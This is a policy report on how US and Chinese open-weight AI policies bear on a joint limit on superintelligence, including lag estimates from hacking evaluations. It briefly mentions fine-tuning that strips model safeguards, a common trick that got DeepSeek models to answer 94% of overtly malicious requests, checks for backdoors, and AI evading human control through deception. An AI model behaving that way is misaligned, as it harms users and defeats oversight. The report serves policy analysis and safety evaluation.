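# US and Chinese promotion of open-weight AI in 2025 and what it means for limits on superintelligence

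## What open-weight AI is and why both governments favoured it by 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model. In July 2025 the United States and China each issued a national AI policy that encouraged open-weight models and also named serious risks from AI. The two countries compete to lead in AI. Any agreement between them to limit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, would have to allow for the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

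### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model takes in text, runs a long calculation on it and produces more text. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the output suits the purpose. Most companies with frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) keep them closed, which means the weights stay on the company's own servers and customers can use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

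The fullest official account of what changes when developers publish a model's weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Outsiders can fine-tune a published model, which means training it a little further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This takes far less money, computing power and skill than building a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, and whoever removes them can share the altered copy. People trick closed models into misbehaving too, as NTIA concedes, but open-weight models have fewer safeguards overall.

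Users who run a model on their own machines also keep their data private, which matters to hospitals and banks. But the developer cannot see what they do with the model, and cannot withdraw it once they have downloaded it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has it and can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party could control it.

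NTIA adds, however, that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order to take them down can be enforced. This matters for superintelligence because a very powerful model would probably be large, at least at first. But developers also publish small models trained to imitate their large ones, and these can run almost anywhere.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", although newspapers and governments often use the two interchangeably. Many people in the field reserve "open-source AI" for models released with their training data and training code, so that others could rebuild them. Few developers release this much, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Licences also vary. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial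 use of its V3 model, released in December 2024, but released its next model, R1, under the MIT License, which permits nearly everything. Intermediate options include giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages so that problems can surface before access widens.

"Diffusion" is more troublesome because policy writers use it for two different things. Sometimes they mean adoption, in which firms, schools and ministries across an economy start to use AI, whoever made it and whether or not its weights are public. At other times they mean the copying of model weights across borders. Meinhardt and colleagues use the word both ways. Either can happen without the other. For example, a closed chatbot can have a billion users without its weights ever leaving the company's data centres. A government that wants as much adoption as possible can therefore still object to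 the spread of particular weights.

### How Washington got there

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected 332 public comments, held two public events and published its review in July 2024. The review covered "dual-use foundation models": general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example is close to what people fear from superintelligence.

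NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. If a search engine already returns the same dangerous instructions, for example, publishing the weights adds little risk. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to models. NTIA (2024) described this approach to the press as "embracing openness" while actively monitoring risks.

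NTIA wanted the government to measure, among other things, the lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the lag is roughly how long officials have before anyone can download the same ability. NTIA acknowledged that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. That may be soon enough for a closed model, since its owner can still withdraw it, but it is too late for an open-weight model.

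The American government already cautiously favoured openness before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. NTIA had considered three options (restricting the weights, monitoring them, or accepting and even promoting openness) and had chosen monitoring. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shifted policy to promoting openness.

### How Beijing got there

China's commitment is older, at least in official policy. In July 2017, years before today's language models, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a strategy to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)*, a translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), lists "Open-Source and Open" as one of the strategy's four basic principles. The principle calls on companies, universities and research institutes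 to share what they make, and for civilian and military results to flow in both directions, so China's idea of openness was never purely civilian or idealistic. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the official language on openness as diverse and often vague, and say that support began with software and now extends to models.

China's national AI plan produced few notable results at first. In October 2022 the United States cut off exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there, five years into the plan. Many Chinese companies began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

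On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text it handles, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Investors feared that such a capable model might need fewer chips, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but users liked it, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough.

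DeepSeek seems to have had little direct help from the state, if any, so it would be a mistake to credit R1 to the 2017 plan. The state had helped mostly indirectly over the years, through engineering education, research funding, computing infrastructure and a friendly climate. High-level political recognition came only after V3 had become well known, when Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium. Officials and competitors then moved quickly. At least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek models into their systems, according to a March 2025 report. In June 2025 the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

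In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no imminent sign that Beijing's support for open-weight AI would weaken, but they think a serious AI accident or a national security threat could lead it to constrain open-weight development quickly. They point to reports of travel restrictions on DeepSeek executives, the abrupt crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020, and officials' growing concern about misuse of open models.

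### What each side hoped to gain

China's most concrete reason for favouring open weights is its shortage of chips. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to run it for every customer, whereas customers can run an open-weight model on hardware they supply themselves. DeepSeek and its rival Z.ai have no large cloud business and appear to rely on other firms' computers to serve many of their clients. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' different path to industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy focus.

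Open models may also create a market for Chinese chips, because a model that runs well on those chips gives foreign customers another reason to buy them. The evidence for this is indirect. Chinese developers adapt their models to the chips they can get at home, and Huawei, which makes AI chips and sells cloud services, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud offering in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

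Open weights also reduce the need for trust, because a foreign firm that would never send its data to a company in Hangzhou can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Researchers at the Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to earn standing among their peers abroad. Beijing also uses the models in its diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 promotes open-source AI, and Chinese officials offer shared models and infrastructure to African governments as help with development, in implicit contrast with American export controls. It is doubtful that recipients gain independence. As Meinhardt and colleagues observe, a country that rents an open model through a foreign firm's cloud still depends on that firm.

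American officials speak more of standards. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declares that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards" and collect the economic and security rewards. Open weights serve that aim because developers gather around models they can modify, and much of the benefit from their tools and improvements returns to the original maker. By February 2025, a month after R1, modified versions of Chinese models already outnumbered modified versions of American ones among new uploads to Hugging Face, according to the US government's AI testing centre. The worry that developers will build on Chinese models instead of American ones has lasted. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

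These motives are commercial and geopolitical on both sides, and most of them depend on models that are cheap and good enough for their users. A ministry in Nairobi or a start-up in Ohio does not need superintelligence, so a limit on only the most capable models could be compatible with most of these motives. That becomes less likely if users expect more as the best models improve, because a government that holds back its strongest open model then risks losing developers to a rival that releases its own.

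### What a limit could apply to, and two words that mislead

A joint limit is a restriction that both governments accept on AI above some level of capability. It could cover training, barring developers in both countries from building such a system. It could cover release, letting developers build the system but requiring them to keep the weights private. Or it could cover use, allowing the system to exist but barring certain users or purposes.

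Promoting open weights conflicts with some of these limits more than others. A ban on training above a threshold is compatible with publishing every model below it. A limit on release does restrict what both governments have encouraged, but may restrict it only slightly. Under tiered governance, developers release ordinary models freely, stronger ones face review and only the most sensitive stay private. A limit on use is the hardest to combine with open weights, because someone has to be able to see what people do with a model and stop them, and a developer who has published the weights can do neither.

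"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. On 29 September 2026, however, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. NTIA used the same passage of the US Code to define artificial intelligence in 2024, and it is broad enough to cover a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, while *AI by any other name?*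 (Dickey) notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

The White House now applies "SI" to lessons for schoolchildren and to the export of American chips and models. Its website also attaches the label to an export order from July 2025, more than a year before the renaming. Senator Bernie Sanders was clearly using the older, narrower meaning when he called, around the start of December 2026, for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Spelling is a rough guide to which meaning is intended, since the industry generally writes one word and the renaming order writes two with capitals, but this doesn't help with spoken remarks. When Trump said on 4 December 2026 that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, he could have meant AI in general or its most extreme form. An official American statement about "Super Intelligence"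 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a position on superintelligence.

The Chinese side's terms are hard to translate because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English speakers in AI policy tend to use "safety" for harm that a system causes through failure or misbehaviour and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state, so a translator has to choose between them. In the 2017 plan, Creemers and colleagues translate *anquan* as "safe" in a passage on the development of AI ("safe, reliable, and controllable") and as "secure" in another on its applications ("secure and controllable"). A Chinese official who promises *anquan* may mean protection from a runaway system, a foreign hacker or a threat to political stability, so negotiators who signed a text on "AI safety" could find that they had agreed to different things.

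## What the 2025 policy documents say and how commentators read them

Three official texts encouraging open models appeared within five weeks in the summer of 2025. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. On 26 July, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), or "the Shanghai plan", which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in English on its website. On 26 August, the State Council (2025) released its Opinions on "AI+", an initiative to bring AI into every part of China's economy. Commentators use "China's plan" for either Chinese text, although the Shanghai plan is addressed to the rest of the world and the AI+ Opinions are addressed to Chinese officials.

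### Who issued them and with what authority

The American plan grew out of an executive order that Trump signed soon after taking office. The White House science office, the national security adviser and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, led the work, according to *China's New AI Plan* (Zhang, 2025), a comparison for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so most of it has no effect until an agency acts. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (Akin, 2025), a law firm's summary, counts more than 100 directives. Trump signed three executive orders at the same time, none of them about open weights. They covered ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, expected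 the plan's value to depend on such orders and on what the agencies did next.

It is harder to say whose plan the Shanghai text is. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names the conference as its publisher. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan's thirteen points there, according to *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, a set of comments by Atlantic Council staff. In *A new paradigm*, written for the state newspaper China Daily, Liu (2025) credits China and unnamed "global partners". The plan is a non-binding appeal to everyone from governments to individual citizens. It is useful mainly as a guide to what Beijing would like other countries to support.

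The AI+ Opinions carry more weight inside China. The State Council sent them to every ministry and provincial government as an official directive and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of coordination. Zhang expects ambitious local officials to study the wording for signs of what Beijing will favour. Zhang thinks the American plan will not get the same support from the federal bureaucracy. However, it gives far more detail about which agency should do what.

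| | America's AI Action Plan | Shanghai plan | AI+ Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | White House | World AI Conference | State Council |
| Authority | Recommendations to federal agencies | Non-binding international appeal | Directive to ministries and provinces |
| Open models | Developer decides; government is supportive | International open-source communities; open flow of "non-sensitive" resources | Open-source projects with international influence |
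| Main instruments | Easier access to computing power; help for small firms | Shared platforms, safety guidelines, compliance system | Academic credit, evaluation and incentives |
| Adoption target | No figure | No figure | Smart devices and AI agents: over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| Risks and responses | Cyberattacks, weapons, flaws in foreign models; government testing | Misuse and data security; tiered management | Opaque models, false output, bias; graded management |
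| Ceiling on capability | None | None | None |

### Open models: leaving it to developers or rewarding them

The White House's support for open models surprised observers. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called it a possible opportunity for middle powers such as the United Kingdom. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some administration members worried about China benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The AI Action Plan does not discuss the risks of open models. It leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and asks the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

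In practice, most of the support is help getting computing power. Start-ups and academics often cannot afford large-scale computing because cloud companies want long contracts. The White House proposed a financial market where these users could buy computing time in smaller amounts, for immediate or later use, much as traders buy commodities. It also wanted to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data, and to publish a new research strategy. It asked NTIA, the agency that had reviewed open weights in 2024, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

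None of these measures pays companies to publish models or penalises them for keeping models closed. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April 2026 that American laboratories had less commercial reason than Chinese ones to release strong open-weight models, with exceptions such as Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Chan suggested that policymakers consider financial or other incentives, which the plan had left out.

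The State Council proposed incentives aimed more at people than at companies. It encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credit and to recognise them when assessing faculty. It also asked for a wider system to evaluate and reward such contributions. Zhang describes this as the government giving academic awards, which is a little too strong, since the universities would decide and the Opinions set no amounts or deadlines.

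The Opinions differ from the American plan, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A student can earn credit for improving a software tool or a dataset without publishing a model's weights. The Opinions do not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to release anything, and they do not specify when a company should withhold a model. The American plan explicitly leaves that decision to the developer, and the Opinions do so by omission. To limit releases later, Washington would have to qualify a principle it had stated publicly, while Beijing would have to tell universities and local officials to stop rewarding something it had asked them to reward.

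Of these documents, the Shanghai plan comes closest to tiered governance of open models. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for those communities, and a compliance system. It also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some resources are too sensitive to share, but it does not specify which ones or who would decide. The AI+ Opinions, issued a month later, have no such qualification in their passages on open source, so the phrase may not reflect settled domestic policy.

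The American plan also leaves a little room for later restrictions. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, thinks it arguably leaves intact NTIA's earlier refusal to permanently rule out restrictions, as he writes in the center's annotated edition of the plan, *Noteworthy* (2025). But he also thought that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in capability and use, and that catching up should come first.

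### Adoption targets, risk and the missing ceiling

Of the three texts, only the AI+ Opinions set numerical targets. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and the devices include connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The Opinions do not define the rate, so 70% could refer to people, households, companies or products. Zhang takes it to mean the share of the country that has adopted the technology, but points out that there is no objective way to check whether China has met the target. The targets may still matter, because officials now have a reason to start programmes that show commitment to them.

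These are adoption targets, so China could presumably reach 90% with closed models or with models well behind the frontier, and a ban on training superintelligence would not prevent that.

The White House set no comparable figure, although it considered slow adoption in large organisations a bigger obstacle than a shortage of models. It proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and told agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit. Zhang finds the American approach to adoption more careful than the Chinese one because it includes measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

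The American plan is the most specific about risk. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness against attack. Research on control bears directly on superintelligence, but the plan's stated reason is that the military can make fuller use of systems whose behaviour it can predict.

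The Shanghai plan refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposes risk assessment, emergency response and ways to trace how people use AI services. It also suggests managing AI by category and tier. The main passage on risk in the State Council's AI+ Opinions is the last of fourteen numbered items. It covers models whose workings nobody can inspect, bias, and hallucinations (false output presented as fact). The State Council calls there for monitoring, warning and emergency systems, and for "categorized and graded management". Neither document explains whether the grades would depend on a model's capability, its use or something else.

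Zhang quotes a September 2025 interview with Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped to draft the Opinions. Zhou recalled a consensus among the drafters that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, could equally mean "security".

None of the three documents proposes a limit on AI capability, and none mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The White House stated the opposite aim, that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. The omission is only weak evidence about whether either government would accept a joint limit, because the American plan listed near-term tasks and the AI+ Opinions dealt with using existing technology.

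Chan goes further and argues that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for industry and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. If so, Beijing would give up less than Washington by accepting a limit. But Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and a limit on training would bind them.

### The argument that the two strategies converged

*The AI Action Plans*, an article in the American online law and security journal Just Security, makes the fullest case that the two countries were moving towards each other. The journal lists it among the work of Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who studies China's AI policy. The article compares the White House plan with the Shanghai plan but does not cover the State Council's Opinions, so it mentions AI+ only as the slogan of a Chinese initiative.

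Singer sees the US and Chinese governments converging in their approaches to AI adoption, exports and safety. The Biden administration had focused on the capabilities of frontier models, partly because it thought AI might soon start improving itself rapidly. China had spent several years disciplining its technology companies and controlling content, then relaxed some of those measures to revive growth. By July 2025 both governments wanted ordinary industries such as health care and agriculture to use AI, and both wanted to win foreign users through open models and government help for exporters.

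Singer argues that safety had become a secondary aim for both governments, though the US had downgraded it since Biden left office while China had slowly begun to say more about the risks of frontier AI. In Singer's reading, both governments believed they could manage the risks after gaining a competitive advantage, and neither wanted strict safety measures that its rival might ignore.

The article does not cover the AI+ Opinions, which would have strengthened the claim about adoption. They set numerical targets for adoption and carry the State Council's authority, while the Shanghai plan does neither. They also have only one main item on risk, which fits the claim about safety. The United States has converged less fully, because the White House added adoption as an aim but kept its earlier aim of leading at the frontier. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, takes the opposite view from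 Singer in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), writing that the two countries "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership".

Singer's case is weakest where it pairs exports with open models. Both can serve the goal of influence, but only exports let a government refuse a customer. The American export programme offers chips, models, software and standards in a single package to countries that join what the White House calls "America's AI alliance", and Singer acknowledges that Washington means to choose its customers. It cannot choose who uses published weights, even to keep them from China. The same American plan that encourages open models also promises to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", and it does not explain how to do both.

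In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) take a view between these two positions. They agree that both countries now see open models as a source of influence abroad, but say the frameworks of the two action plans diverge.

### Alliances, the United Nations and testing

Commentators who stress the differences between the American and Chinese plans tend to start with tone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* points out that Trump's epigraph to the American plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Shanghai plan names no rival and presents AI as a public good for the whole world. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* concludes that AI governance could split into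 rival blocs and finds no credible mechanism in either plan for bridging the differences.

Tone is poor evidence of policy, since a government that talks about cooperation may also want customers. The Atlantic Council's Kenton Thibaut describes the two visions as starkly contrasting, but also notes that Huawei had long sold governments an all-in-one "AI in a Box", and welcomes Washington's belated recognition that such packages are central to China's strategy. Here the United States is copying a Chinese method, which supports Singer's view.

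The disagreement over institutions is more substantial. The White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and threatened tariffs on those that supplied what America withheld. It preferred agreements among selected countries to "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". Tech Policy Press's *The US Aims to Win the AI Race But China Wants to Win Friends First* notes that the word "governance" hardly appears in the American plan, and then mostly in passages about countering Chinese influence.

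The Shanghai plan makes the United Nations the main channel for AI governance and backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. The AI+ Opinions give the UN the same role. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council sees self-interest here too, and argues that Beijing uses UN bodies to promote its own model of state control.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit superintelligence would fit awkwardly into either country's plan, though neither plan rules it out. The American plan treats China as the country that controls are meant to contain, and the Chinese plan gives no special place to a deal between two powers. Mark Scott, also of the Atlantic Council, was asked whether the plans left room for cooperation. He suggested technical standards, shared datasets in fields such as public health, and lessons about power grids, which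 are modest possibilities that would not restrict what anyone builds.

The idea that both sides had relegated safety looks weakest on testing. The American plan assigns testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department. CAISI would work with developers to examine frontier models for national security risks, and would check Chinese models for censorship, backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Bullock listed these evaluations first among the plan's promising recommendations. Singer concedes that they are more sophisticated than anything in the Shanghai plan, and that both countries' testing systems could support stricter measures if the dangers became real.

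Still, the White House did not say what should happen when a model fails a test. The plan does not require developers to submit a model before publishing its weights, or to withhold one that CAISI finds dangerous. Its firmest safeguard applies to synthetic DNA rather than AI. Federally funded research institutions would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. The rule could help even against an open-weight model, because a person with dangerous instructions would still need the materials, but it would do little about a system that was dangerous in some other way.

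The White House also described the risks in American frontier models as "likely to be a preview" of the capabilities foreign adversaries would soon have. CAISI's tests could therefore give officials some warning of those capabilities, but a limit on American developers alone would at best delay them.

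## What model tests and usage data mean for a limit on superintelligence

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

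### How far open-weight models trail

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 would normally need someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

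AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. The headline range therefore describes the leading open-weight model, and DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they have no defenders or alarms. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

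Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the Beijing company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. The two agencies used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable models turned an average of 20 flaws into full control of the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. In an attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the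 two best closed models completed it six and seven times. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

The agencies did not convert these scores into a gap in months, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a rough idea of it. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of the long hacking scenarios in one set. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 can now solve some too, though the best closed models remain much more reliable.

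The US government's first published evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, is less useful for measuring the lag because it compared countries, and one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, against 8% for the American models. But resistance to tricks does not stop people who run a model themselves, as CAISI noted when it tested GLM-5.2, so the difference is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with either country's open models.

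In May 2026 CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI estimated each model's ability from its results in five fields, and V4 came out level with a closed model eight months older. The estimated gap was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and five months on AISI's short hacking tasks. Negotiators who wanted to write a particular lag into an agreement would first have to agree on the tests.

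Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general also vary. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates its July study, gives four to eight months based on outside data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced its finding in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days an open-weight model took to reach an earlier frontier score.

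| Estimate | Date | Models and field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models, general | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 93 days |
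| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general | 177 days |

The tests differ too much for these dates to show that the lag shrank steadily. AISI's comparison with its own 2025 results is better evidence that it shrank, at least for hacking.

### How dangerous OpenAI could make its own open model

A lag measured on the model as published could be misleading if someone can make that model much more dangerous afterwards. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained private copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking.

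The altered copies of gpt-oss improved substantially in biology, partly because they no longer refused to answer, but hardly at all in hacking. They generally scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, in the company's own tests, and about level with it in outside biology tests. They were at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

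In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged itself by its own rules, without outside oversight, and that comparing a model with existing ones sets a standard that changes as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues partly agree, warning that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if each adds only a little. This is a serious problem for the marginal-risk approach that NTIA recommended in 2024. Wallace and colleagues also did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so those models may be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

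For superintelligence, the most important gap in OpenAI's testing is self-improvement, which the company's safety framework also tracks. Wallace and colleagues did not test it because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in this area and that modest extra training would not change that. Leaving it out was reasonable for a 2025 model, but a test meant to support a limit on superintelligence would have to include it.

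### Downloads and actual use

Chinese companies made 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face, according to Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper in The Wire China. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A ban on release only for American companies would therefore leave a large part of the supply unaffected.

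Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one downloaded copy may serve a million people or sit unused. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the attention it received. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled in late March, although the comparison is months out of date and leaves out ChatGPT.

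If much of the use goes through companies like Fireworks, governments could enforce a limit on use mainly through the legal orders to data centres that NTIA described.

### An illustration: agreeing in month 3 or month 9

As an illustration, suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability in month 0, and open-weight models lag by four to seven months. An open-weight model with the same capability would then appear between month 4 and month 7. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit that took effect immediately, only the closed model would have the capability in month 3, but by month 9 anyone could download a model that has it.

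| Limit on | Agreed in month 3 | Agreed in month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops stronger models, and open-weight rivals still in training | Stops stronger models and large-scale retraining of published ones |
| Release | Keeps the capability on company servers | Too late for this capability, but keeps stronger models private |
| Use | Companies can enforce it on all their customers | Companies can enforce it on closed models and hosted copies, but not on private copies |

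A limit on training might not be enough even in month 3, because a developer who plans to publish in month 4 has probably finished most of the training already. Only a limit on release would then stop the developer from publishing the weights. Either limit could also fail if a developer in a third country ignored it.

However, an agreement in month 9 would be too late only for this capability. If a closed model gains a more dangerous one in month 6, open-weight models would be expected to match it between month 10 and month 13, so the agreement would still come in time to keep those models' weights private.

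A lag measured on hacking may not hold for superintelligence. AISI warns against applying its figures to other capabilities and says they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI measures the lag from release dates, so its figures leave out any stronger model that a company has not released. The lag could grow if the leading company used AI to speed up its own research, or disappear if someone stole its model's weights.

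The lag also matters less if the main fear is that people will lose control of the system. That could happen on the developer's own servers before anyone else has a copy. Only a limit on training agreed beforehand would prevent it.

### Whether open release and a joint limit are compatible

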